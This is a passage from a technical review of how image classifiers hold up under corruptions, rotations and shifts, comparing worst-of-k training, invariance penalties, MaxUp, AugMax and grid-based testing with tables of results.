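The best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average-case performance and leaves the worst case to research on adversarial attacks. An earlier paper on the dataset, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), describes the usual score. For each type of corruption, the tester combines a model's errors over the five severities and divides them by the errors of AlexNet, an old network. The score is the average of the results for all 15 types.

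A network's average score across corruption types can rise while its performance on one type gets much worse. In tests by Ford and colleagues, training a CIFAR-10 network against small pixel changes improved its overall score, but its accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

Here too, a combination of edits can be worse than each edit alone. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves, but 10% accurate on the downloadable version of the same images. The only difference was that the downloadable files had also gone through JPEG compression, whose effect people can barely see.

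A benchmark could report worst-case performance as either the accuracy under the single most harmful corruption type or the share of images classified correctly under every type. Volpi and Murino's search measures the first, but for chains of edits. Suppose a model is tested on two images in fog and in noise, and gets image A right only in fog and image B right only in noise. Its accuracy is 50% on average and 50% on its worst type, but the share of images it gets right under both types is 0%.

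Recent papers mostly report averages or look for the corruptions that are worst for the dataset as a whole. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) drew 100,000 images at each severity, spread across 19 corruption types. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so each appeared about twice per severity, too few times to find its worst type. *SwordBench* (2026) measured how much accuracy CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, lost under every type and severity. It then focused on the two kinds of noise that consistently lowered accuracy, using five random seeds for each. This selects harmful types for the whole dataset, not for each image. Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, counted changed answers image by image in their test of vision-language models.

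Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, also scored each image on the worst of a few fixed versions. Their basic CIFAR-10 network classified 70.1% of unmodified images correctly. Accuracy fell to 32.2% under the worst of five versions with different amounts of fine detail removed, to 20.8% under the worst of six contrast settings, and to 8.7% under the worst of five rotations between 0° and 60°. On ImageNet-C, they reported the usual average instead.

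### Has the worst copy become unrecognisable?

Taking a maximum favours extreme copies, some of which may no longer show the object. The risk grows with the number of draws, as it does with shifts that push an object out of the frame, and the colour search made up to 1,000 draws per image. Volpi and Murino acknowledge this risk in their own method, which does not require edited images to keep their content and relies instead on mild edits and short chains. Some of the chains that defeated the face detector had erased features such as the nose.

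In the contrast experiment by Wang, Huang and colleagues, worst-case training seems to have got stuck on the hardest versions of each image. With pixel values x between 0 and 1, the six versions were x, x/2, x/4 and the negatives 1 − x, (1 − x)/2 and (1 − x)/4. Training kept choosing the two quarter-strength versions instead of covering all six as it should have, and chose the half-strength ones only 10–15% as often. They suspect this happened because quarter-strength images are inherently hard to recognise. For rotations and fine detail, training chose all the versions about equally often. Their preferred method, worst-case training with an added invariance penalty, had the best worst-case accuracy on the other two CIFAR-10 sets, but on contrast it got 63.3%, below the 67.1% of worst-case training without the penalty.

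The counts support half of this explanation: training did concentrate on the faintest images, but nobody tested whether people could recognise them. Dividing every pixel by four removes almost no information, since multiplying by four restores the picture, apart from rounding. On MNIST, the same method with the same six versions reached a worst-case accuracy of 98.9%, so those digits were recognisable, though hard for an untrained network.

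Retraining offers a way to check, without human judges, whether a chain of edits destroys the content of most images. A chain that does so should defeat every model, however it was trained. Volpi and Murino ran new searches against each retrained network, over the same set of chains. For the MNIST networks trained on chains from a search, they found nothing that pushed accuracy below about 98%. The ordinary network's accuracy of 12.2% was therefore due to a weakness in the network rather than a loss of image content. The same is true of most of the drop in performance on CIFAR-10 and CamVid. The check can't be applied to the face detector, which nobody retrained, and it leaves open whether content was lost in the 31% of images that defeated Hosseini and Poovendran's network trained on recoloured images.

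Some of the remaining failures may be on ambiguous images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. An unrestricted search found errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. When they restricted the search to images that the task could produce, 90% of the errors disappeared, and the rest tended to lie near the true boundary, where people also find the images hard. If natural edits behave similarly, limiting a test to realistic images will reduce the number of failures, and a larger share of those left will be on images that people find hard.

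A tester can also tighten the limits in advance. SwordBench leaves out the highest ImageNet-C severity because it often hides the object. This matters much more for a maximum than for an average, because CLIP lost the most accuracy at that level and a search over all five severities would usually choose it. For colour attacks, *Natural Color Fool* (2022) uses a library of realistic colour distributions to guide its changes, whereas an earlier attack tried random colours on regions that people pay little attention to.

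Human checks are the most direct answer, provided people are asked the right question. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate real and altered photographs on a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". None of the six attacks they tested, including the random colour shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran, produced images that passed as unmodified. But a photograph can look edited and still clearly show a lizard. For a worst-of-k test, people need to say what the image shows, and to see only the copy of each image that the test selected as worst. Shankar and colleagues' review of neighbouring video frames came close to this, and most of the drop in accuracy remained.

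## Training on the worst of k draws

A search for transformed copies that a model handles badly can be used for training as well as testing. Random augmentation already trains on transformed copies, but the model soon classifies most of them correctly. At each step, worst-of-k training instead uses the copy that the model handles worst out of k random draws.

### The algorithm and its cost

The ideal training goal is a min-max problem:

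min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over t in S of L(θ; t(x), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label of image x, and L for the loss on the transformed image t(x). The inner maximum finds the most harmful transformation of each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for rotations and shifts, so Engstrom and colleagues approximated it with ten random draws:

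1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, draw ten transformations uniformly from the allowed range.
3. Run the current model on all ten copies and record the loss on each.
4. Keep the copy with the highest loss.
5. Update the parameters using the kept copies only.

New transformations are drawn each time an image comes up in training. With k = 10, the copy kept for training, the one with the highest loss, is among the most harmful tenth of that image's transformations about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Its loss is below the median for that image once in 1,024 times.

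Ordinary training runs each image forward through the network once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradient. Worst-of-10 training runs ten transformed copies of the image forward but only the copy with the highest loss backward, because the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient of that copy's loss. This takes eleven passes instead of two, and Engstrom and colleagues put the increase in training time at a factor of roughly six. Trying all 775 grid settings would take 776 passes, nearly 400 times the ordinary number.

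### Gains over random augmentation

Both methods in the table trained on the same range of rotations and shifts as the tests.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
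| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Random accuracy rose much less, by 1.4 and 4.6 points, so testing only single random draws would miss most of the benefit.

On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 10 points from the standard model's 75.96%, but worst-of-10 training did not lower it. This is surprising, since worst-of-10 training uses even fewer mild transformations. Random augmentation also lowered accuracy under the worst shift alone from the standard model's 60.42% to 45.72%, and raised accuracy under the worst rotation alone only from 44.98% to 47.25%. Worst-of-10 training left accuracy under the worst shift about the same, at 61.18%, and raised accuracy under the worst rotation to 61.06%.

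Widening the training range to 40° and about 13% of the image size raised grid accuracy to 71.15% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it to 50.23% on ImageNet. Worst-of-10 training used several times as much computation as random augmentation, and the comparison included no randomly augmented model with an equal budget.

### Voting over random copies

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that requires no retraining. It makes several copies of each input image, randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and outputs the model's most frequent prediction across the copies. Running the model on every copy multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

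Voting helps when the model is right on most nearby copies and hurts when it is wrong on most of them. Suppose the system takes nine votes and needs a majority for the correct label. If the model fails on 30% of the copies, voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 90%. If it fails on 60%, voting lowers that chance from 40% to 27%.

| Model | Clean, single prediction | Clean, vote | Grid, single prediction | Grid, vote |
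|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 98.71% | 26.02% | 18.80% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 80.37% | 2.80% | 7.85% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02% | 92.70% | 58.90% | 69.65% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 93.38% | 69.17% | 77.33% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 73.19% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96% | 72.44% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 74.92% | 52.76% | 56.45% |

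The standard CIFAR-10 model lost 12 points of clean accuracy, because voting replaced upright photographs with tilted ones, which the model doesn't handle as well. The standard MNIST model lost 7 points of grid accuracy. If the attack has already turned a digit by 30°, the vote may turn it another 15°, and a network trained only on upright digits is then likely to misclassify most of the copies.

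On CIFAR-10, voting with the randomly augmented model gave about the same grid accuracy (69.65%) as worst-of-10 training without voting (69.17%). A developer could therefore get this much robustness by doing extra computation either once, during training, or in small amounts at every prediction. On ImageNet, voting was 8 points less accurate than worst-of-10 training. The two methods combine well, and the best combinations reached 98.47% on MNIST, 81.52% on CIFAR-10 and 56.45% on ImageNet.

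### Penalising changed outputs

Worst-of-k training lowers the loss on a harmful copy without directly requiring the model to treat the copy and the original alike. Yang and colleagues added an invariance penalty that does:

total loss = L(x, y) + λ × D(f(x′), f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output for the original image, f(x′) is its output for the transformed copy, D measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their most successful choice for D was usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For output probabilities p on the copy and q on the original, it is

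D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The penalty is zero when the model assigns the same probabilities to the transformed copy and the original. If it assigns the copy 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the original 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.23. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so it can be above zero even when the model classifies the copy correctly.

The copy x′ can be a single random draw, the worst of k draws, or the result of a gradient search. The main loss can use the original image (as in the formula), the copy, or both. Yang and colleagues tested many of these combinations on a 32-layer residual network. The table gives averages over five training runs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number digits from street photographs. The penalty is the KL divergence throughout.

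| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| One random draw, with penalty | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
| Worst-of-10, with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |
| Gradient search, with penalty | 89.98% | 78.93% | 96.14% | 92.42% |

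Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training removed more than a fifth of the remaining grid errors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on single random draws gave higher grid accuracy than worst-of-10 training without a penalty, with a fraction of the computation. However, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower, and on SVHN its grid accuracy was only a third of a point higher.

The penalised results are slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images. That choice is unlikely to explain gains of 6 points or more, since the penalised models beat the unpenalised ones over a wide range of λ.

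Networks with built-in geometric structure did no better. One design, which builds quarter-turns, shifts and reflections into its layers, reached a grid accuracy of 71.64% on CIFAR-10 after training with random rotations, lower than every penalised row in the table. A two-stage system first estimates how far an image has been turned and shifted. When it used that estimate to transform the altered image back, its grid accuracy was at most 44.88%. Yang and colleagues also report up to 84.31% for this system, but they got that figure by subtracting the estimate from the attack's own settings and then transforming the original image once, which a system in use couldn't do.

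### When robustness costs no clean accuracy

Research on small pixel changes has produced examples in which any robust model must be less accurate on clean data. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no such trade-off exists for transformations like rotation. Their proof again groups all the versions of one image. A model is invariant if it gives the same output for every image in a group.

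The first step is to show that the model with the lowest worst-case loss is invariant. If a model gives different outputs within one group, the worst-case loss uses the most harmful of them for every image in the group. Replacing them all with the single output that has the lowest average loss can't increase the worst-case loss. An invariant model has the same loss on all versions of an image, so its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss. Minimizing the ordinary loss among invariant models therefore also minimizes the worst-case loss, which justifies the penalty.

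The second step uses their assumption that, within a group, the specific version gives no further information about the label. For example, a blurry photograph might show a cat with probability 0.9 and a fox with probability 0.1, whether or not it is tilted. The best output is then 0.9 and 0.1 for both versions, so making the model invariant does not increase its loss. The assumption fails for handwritten sixes and nines if half-turns are allowed. If upright sixes and nines are equally common, the best an invariant model can do is give each digit a probability of one half. Its loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, on images that another model could classify perfectly.

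The argument requires that the groups don't overlap. With small pixel changes, each image has its own neighbourhood, and these neighbourhoods overlap, so a chain of small steps can lead from an image that is clearly a cat to one that is clearly a dog. A model can't give the same output along the whole chain without losing accuracy.

If, in addition, every version in a group really occurs in the data, ordinary training should also lead to an invariant model. SVHN comes close to this condition because house numbers appear at many angles, and worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised clean accuracy there from 95.48% to 96.13%. On CIFAR-10 the same method lowered it from 92.11% to 90.41%. The drop is consistent with the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a class of models that includes every invariant function. A 32-layer network trained on 50,000 photographs meets neither assumption.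 The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict, but a real network may still lose some clean accuracy when it is trained for robustness.

A developer can also recover clean accuracy by training on both the original and the worst copy. Without a penalty term, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.76% to 93.44% but lowered grid accuracy from 71.17% to 68.14%.

### How much a larger k helps

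Yang and colleagues trained with the KL penalty and used the original image in the main loss. Their grid accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 73.40% for k = 1 (also listed as 73.50%), 77.34% for k = 10 and 77.52% for k = 20. Going from ten draws to twenty gained 0.18 points, about the standard error of each figure, and by their estimate made training take about three times as long. With another penalty, the squared difference between the outputs, the same increase in k gained 0.9 points.

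Increasing k brings diminishing returns, partly because the expected rank of the worst draw rises more slowly as k grows. If one ranks all the transformations of an image from least to most harmful, the worst of k random draws lies on average k/(k + 1) of the way up, which is 50% for one draw, 91% for ten and 95% for twenty. Going from ten draws to twenty therefore changes the training copies very little, unless the few most harmful transformations are far worse than the rest.

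Engstrom and colleagues had conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst transformation would improve training further. The small gain from k = 20 doesn't settle this, because twenty draws still usually miss a failure that covers 1% of the range.

### A poor attack that works well in training

The best CIFAR-10 result in the table came from training against a first-order search, the kind of attack that ten random draws had clearly beaten in testing. The search starts from a random setting and takes five gradient steps. It was a weak attack in these experiments too. One network trained against it without a penalty had a clean accuracy of 91.83%, which the search lowered only to 89.87% and the grid lowered to 69.74%.

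Whether the gradient search or random draws worked better in training depended on the penalty. Each row of the table compares their grid accuracies on CIFAR-10 with everything else kept the same.

| Training loss | Worst-of-10 | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.17% | 69.74% |
| KL penalty, original image in the main loss | 77.34% | 78.89% |
| Squared-difference penalty, copy in the main loss | 75.90% | 77.80% |

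The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Gradient search scored slightly lower without a penalty (37.87% against 38.21%) and higher with one (52.58% against 49.30%). The computation times are comparable, since five gradient steps take five forward and five backward passes.

One likely reason is that training depends less than an attack does on the result of any single search. An attack fails on an image if its search stops at a low local maximum of the loss, where the model still classifies the image correctly. Training uses each CIFAR-10 image about a hundred times and starts every search from a new random transformation, so no single search has to find the worst one.

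The penalty also makes low peaks more useful. When the model is correct and fairly confident at the top of a peak, the ordinary loss is small, so training on that copy with the ordinary loss alone changes the model little. But the model's output for the copy may still differ noticeably from its output for the original, and the penalty reduces that difference. This would explain why gradient search fell behind only without a penalty.

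The paper doesn't explain why gradient search beat ten random draws. Perhaps gradient search finds the angles and shifts where the output changes quickly, and penalising those changes makes the output vary more smoothly everywhere. Another result is consistent with this idea. A network trained with gradient search and the squared-difference penalty had 88.15% accuracy under the gradient attack and 77.72% under the grid, a gap of about 10 points instead of 20. Gradients may be a better guide when the output varies smoothly, or there may be fewer failures left to miss, and these experiments don't separate the two explanations.

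### Taking the maximum to improve ordinary accuracy

In *MaxUp*, Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) use the same algorithm to improve accuracy on unmodified test images rather than robustness. They make m randomly modified copies of each training example and train on the one with the highest loss, so their m is the k of worst-of-k training. They argue that this favours models whose loss changes slowly around each training example, and that such models generalise better.

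They derive the argument for Gaussian noise. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and let zᵢ be the noise in copy i, with standard deviation σ. If the noise is small, the loss on the copy is approximately

L(x + zᵢ) ≈ L(x) + g · zᵢ

The last term is a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The expected maximum over m copies is therefore approximately

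L(x) + c × σ × ‖g‖

where c is the expected value of the largest of m standard normal draws. It is 0 for m = 1, 1.03 for m = 4, 1.54 for m = 10 and 1.87 for m = 20. Taking the maximum thus adds a penalty on steep slopes. Averaging the loss over the copies adds no such term, however many copies there are, because the positive and negative changes cancel. The penalty grows only with the square root of the logarithm of m, which is another reason to expect little from very large values.

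The derivation covers small Gaussian noise, but the ImageNet experiments used CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image fills. Smoothness is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the ImageNet results.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, CutMix | ImageNet accuracy, CutMix with MaxUp (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|
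| ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.83% | 80.26% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 85.22% | 85.45% |
| Fix-EfficientNet-B8 | 85.57% | 85.80% |

The gains are consistent but small. For ResNet-50, a gain of 0.3 points means about 150 more of the 50,000 validation photographs classified correctly. To save computation, Gong and colleagues only fine-tuned networks that others had already trained, for 5 to 20 passes through the data. The ResNet-50 baseline is CutMix's published score, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

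The results on CIFAR-100 are more reliable, because each is an average over five full training runs. They also show that m can be too large. A 110-layer residual network scored 73.64% with m = 1, 75.26% with m = 4, 75.19% with m = 10 and 74.37% with m = 20. A wider network did best at m = 10, with 82.48%, compared with 81.59% at m = 1. Gong and colleagues recommend larger m for larger networks. A small network may lack the capacity to fit transformed copies that are consistently hard.

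The method also modestly improved language models of that time. The random change blanked out some of the input words, and m was only 2. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 55.01 to 54.27 on a standard set of newspaper text.

The most impressive result came from Gaussian noise. A smoothed classifier outputs the most common prediction over many noisy copies of an image, with a high-probability guarantee that no pixel change below a certain total size alters the answer. On CIFAR-10, plain noise augmentation gave a correct, guaranteed answer for 60% of images at size 0.25 and 6% at size 2.5. Training on the worst of m noisy copies raised these shares to 74% and 17%, while training with a gradient search gave 74% and 14%. Training on noise that the classifier handles badly suits smoothing because the smoothed prediction depends on how the classifier handles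 random noise, even though random noise is a very poor way to find the nearest error among thousands of pixel values.

### How much of the gain comes from the maximum

MaxUp both adds new kinds of random change and selects the worst copy, and its gain could come mostly from the new changes. Ni, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning*, using few-shot classification, where a model must learn new classes from one or five examples of each. At each training step, they drew m augmentations from a pool and trained on the one with the highest loss. In the table, "large pool" means one with many combined augmentations.

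| Augmentation | m | Accuracy, one example per class | Accuracy, five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual flips, crops and colour changes | – | 71.95% | 84.56% |
| CutMix only | 1 | 75.97% | 87.28% |
| CutMix only | 4 | 75.08% | 87.60% |
| Large pool | 1 | 75.44% | 87.47% |
| Large pool | 4 | 76.99% | 88.35% |

With one example per class, a single random draw of CutMix added 4 points, but taking the worst of four draws reduced that gain by almost one point. With the large pool, taking the worst draw added about 1.5 points to the 3.5 gained from random draws. Selecting the worst copy seems to help only when the copies differ in kind. Random augmentation also produced most of the improvement in Volpi and Murino's experiments with chains of image edits.

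### Random edits in the worst mixture

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) combines random draws, which add variety, with a search for difficult images. It builds on AugMix, which passes an image through three random chains of one to three edits and blends the results with the original in random proportions. AugMax keeps the random chains but uses up to ten gradient steps to find the blend with the highest loss. An invariance penalty keeps the model's outputs for the original and the blends close. On ImageNet, one pass through the training data took 5,264 seconds with AugMax, compared with 3,622 for AugMix and 37,162 for training against small pixel changes.

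The tests used corrupted versions of the usual datasets, built like ImageNet-C, and the scores are accuracies averaged over the 15 corruption types. The largest of three networks improved from 89.08% with AugMix to 92.11% with AugMax on CIFAR-10, and from 65.37% to 68.86% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the gain was only 0.4 points, from 34.58% to 35.01%, and accuracy on clean images fell by as much.

Part of the gain came from a change to the network. AugMax's edited images vary so much that Wang and colleagues added a new normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal values separately for clean and edited images and partly image by image. On a smaller network, adding this layer to AugMix raised its score on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 89.01% to 89.74%. Switching from AugMix to AugMax with the same layer raised the score to 90.67%. The search for the worst blend accounts for a little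 over half of the total gain.

Searching more thoroughly for hard images lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose the settings of the edits, such as the angle of a rotation, adversarially and blended the results at random. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 was 56.89%, compared with 62.67% for AugMix, which chooses both the settings and the blend at random. When they chose the blend adversarially too, accuracy fell to 38.65%, below the 48.46% from ordinary training. They conclude that training images must be varied as well as hard. Some of the hardest images may also have been unrecognisable, as may have happened with the quarter-strength images in the earlier contrast experiment.

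The paper includes a worst-of-10 test using the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues. The largest CIFAR-10 network scored 30.30% after ordinary training, 54.30% after AugMix and 63.20% after AugMax. AugMix and AugMax both include rotations and shifts among their random edits, so those networks had already trained on these kinds of changes. AugMax's gain of about 9 points over AugMix reflects both the search and the new normalization layer.

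### Whether random augmentation can catch up

Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that random augmentation underperforms because different transformations of one image can push the model's parameters in opposite directions, so that learning from one copy undoes what the model learned from another. They say the difficulty of the images has little to do with it. They trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by 45°, then retrained it on digits at another angle. Its accuracy on the 45° digits was then 92.1% when the two angles differed by 30° and 25.2% when they differed by 90°. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because random augmentation mixes all the angles throughout training instead of presenting them one after the other.

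Their remedy takes little computation. At regular intervals, they compare the parameters with an earlier saved copy and replace the 80% that have changed most with the average of their old and new values. They tested it on models that train on one type of image and then classify others. The PACS models train on one style of picture and are tested on art, cartoons and sketches, while the Digits models are tested on four sets of digits they weren't trained on.

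| Training | PACS, average | Digits, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.39% | 49.29% |
| Random augmentation | 49.45% | 71.84% |
| Best of five earlier methods | 57.17% | 78.76% |
| Random augmentation with parameter averaging | 58.38% | 78.92% |

Plain random augmentation did worse than all five earlier methods on PACS and worse than three of them on Digits. With parameter averaging, it slightly outperformed the best of them on both. Several of the five use extra computation to search for challenging training images, but none is worst-of-k training as Engstrom and colleagues defined it. Averaging might help those methods too.

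The scores are also averages over unfamiliar images, where training on the worst draw had added little in the other experiments too. Under the worst rotation or shift, plain random augmentation still scored 10 to 20 points lower than worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training on a single random draw with an invariance penalty, which takes less computation, did match worst-of-10 training on this measure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

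## Whether worst-of-k training withstands stronger adversaries

The grid accuracies of worst-of-10 models come from searching 775 settings within the range of rotations and shifts used in training. A stronger adversary could search that range more thoroughly, use transformations outside it, or change the image in another way, such as altering every pixel slightly. Worst-of-10 training holds up well against a more thorough search but gives no measurable protection against small pixel changes.

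### A finer grid

Yang and colleagues repeated their grid test with 7,500 settings, using ten values for each shift direction and 75 for the angle. If the values are evenly spaced, neighbouring settings are about 0.7 pixels and 0.8° apart, compared with 1.5 pixels and 2° on the usual grid. Every model in the table was trained on the worst of ten draws.

| Training | SVHN, 775 | SVHN, 7,500 | CIFAR-10, 775 | CIFAR-10, 7,500 | CIFAR-100, 775 | CIFAR-100, 7,500 |
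|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst copy | 89.75% | 89.29% | 70.35% | 68.28% | 38.21% | 36.04% |
| Worst copy and original | 88.83% | 88.02% | 68.14% | 65.69% | 35.93% | 33.62% |
| Worst copy and original, with penalty | 92.17% | 91.79% | 75.89% | 74.58% | 49.30% | 47.95% |

(The 70.35% is slightly lower than the 71.17% given earlier for the same method, perhaps because the earlier figure was the better of two batch sizes.)

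Searching almost ten times as many settings lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of models with ordinary worst-of-10 training by only 2 points. The same kind of model lost about 21 points between clean images and the coarse grid, so the coarse grid reveals most of the weakness that the finer one can. This is the best argument that the training is sufficient within its range. Each CIFAR-10 image comes up about a hundred times during training, with ten random draws each time, so the model is run on about a thousand random settings of each image.

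Accuracy on the finer grid is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If both grids are evenly spaced, they share only 12 settings, so an image can fail on the coarse grid and pass on the finer one. Counting an image as wrong if it failed on either grid would give slightly lower accuracy.

On all three datasets, accuracy fell most on the finer grid for models trained on the original and the worst copy without a penalty, and least for models trained with the penalty. Yang and colleagues also plotted which rotation angles caused errors on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The failing angles were more fragmented for the model trained on both images without a penalty than for the other two models. A coarse grid easily misses narrow, scattered bands of failures, which would explain why this model lost more accuracy on the finer grid.

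Another reason to test a model with a different search from the one used in training is that the model may have learned to defeat that search without becoming robust. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, for example, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST network against a gradient search that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested it with changes limited by their overall size (the square root of the summed squares) instead of pixel by pixel. The network's accuracy was 78.1% under gradient search but 14.0% under a search that used only the network's decisions.

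The network's first layer had learned to respond mainly to pixel values above certain thresholds, the lowest of which was 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so the gradient gave the search almost no information about which pixels to brighten.

Worst-of-k training uses no gradients to choose a transformation, so hiding the gradient would not lower the training loss. Training could instead remove wide bands of failures and leave narrow ones that random draws seldom hit. The small drops on the 7,500-point grid are good evidence that it did not leave many such failures, at least among those about a degree and a pixel wide.

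### Optimised searches and proofs

When a transformation has too many parameters for a grid search, an optimised search may be the only thorough option. ManiFool, a gradient-based method by Kanbak and colleagues, searches separately towards each of the most likely wrong classes and keeps the smallest transformation that fools the model.

They compared it with Manitest, which is Fawzi and Frossard's outward search over a grid, on 1,000 MNIST digits. The distances below are averages, and the times are per image. A smaller distance means the search found failures closer to the original image.

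| Transformations | ManiFool, distance | ManiFool, time | Manitest, distance | Manitest, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Rotations and shifts | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Rotations, scaling and shifts | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's distances were 1% to 9% too long, and with three or four parameters it was about six to ten times faster. It did much better than the first-order attack of Engstrom and colleagues, perhaps because it makes several searches per image. But the tasks differ, because ManiFool can go as far from the original as it needs to. These figures therefore don't show what share of the failures it would find within a fixed range.

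Kanbak and colleagues also applied ten random transformations of a given size to each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Networks that resisted ManiFool tended to resist random transformations too, but the rankings differed. The 34- and 50-layer residual networks did better relative to an older family of networks under random transformations than under ManiFool.

They then used ManiFool for training. A CIFAR-10 network started with an average distance of 1.13 to the nearest failure under affine transformations, which include stretching and shearing. After one more pass through the training data, the distance was 1.10 with ordinary images, 1.55 with randomly transformed images and 1.78 with the images ManiFool had found. Random transformations of a similar size gave about two thirds of the gain from ManiFool's images.

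The measurements also used ManiFool, so part of its advantage may come from the network having become harder for this particular search to fool. But the network also improved on random transformations. At one fairly large transformation size, its error rate fell by more than 20%, while its clean accuracy dropped by 0.6 points.

Engstrom and colleagues think that training with gradient search works less well than training on the worst of ten random draws because gradient searches get stuck. Yang and colleagues later trained successfully with gradient search, which is a reason to doubt that explanation. But the two papers measure robustness differently, so their results can't settle the matter.

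Even a thorough search can only prove that a failure exists. A certificate proves that no transformation in the set changes the model's answer. A tester can get one by combining a grid with a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Suppose the correct class leads every other class by at least 0.2 in probability at every grid angle, and this lead can change by at most 0.1 per degree. If the grid angles are 2° apart, every angle is within 1° of a grid angle, so the lead never falls below 0.1 and the model is right at every angle. If the lead could change by 0.3 per degree, this grid would be too coarse to give a certificate, and the tester would need angles less than 1.33° apart.

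It is hard to find a valid limit that isn't far too pessimistic. Wang, Xu and colleagues only estimated it for their ImageNet models. Tramèr and Boneh note that provable accuracy is much lower than the accuracy that adversarially trained models achieve in tests, and they expect the gap to grow when a proof must cover several kinds of change.

Random draws cannot supply a certificate, because even thousands of them without a failure only limit how common failures can be.

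### Black corners and mirrored corners

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Engstrom and colleagues compared filling the gaps at the edges of transformed images with black, as they usually did, and with a reflection of the adjoining part of the image. They trained the models in this comparison with random augmentation, not on the worst of ten draws.

| Fill in training | Random, black fill | Random, mirrored fill | Grid, black fill | Grid, mirrored fill |
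|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.09% | 87.67% | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirrored | 88.43% | 91.05% | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Either, at random | 90.98% | 91.28% | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Every test used the same angles and shifts. Filling the gaps with mirrored pixels instead of black lowered the grid accuracy of the model trained with black fill by 19 points. Part of that drop occurred because the mirrored test is harder, since even the model trained with mirrored fill reached only 53.95% on it. The remaining 13 points come from the mismatch between training and testing, which shows that what the model learned was partly specific to tilted pictures with black corners.

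With one random transformation per image, the same change of fill cost only 3.4 points.

Worst-of-10 training draws its copies from the same black-filled images, so there is no obvious reason it would avoid the mismatch. However, we can only guess how much accuracy it would lose. A model that starts with higher grid accuracy might keep more of it, or it might have adapted even more closely to black corners and lose more.

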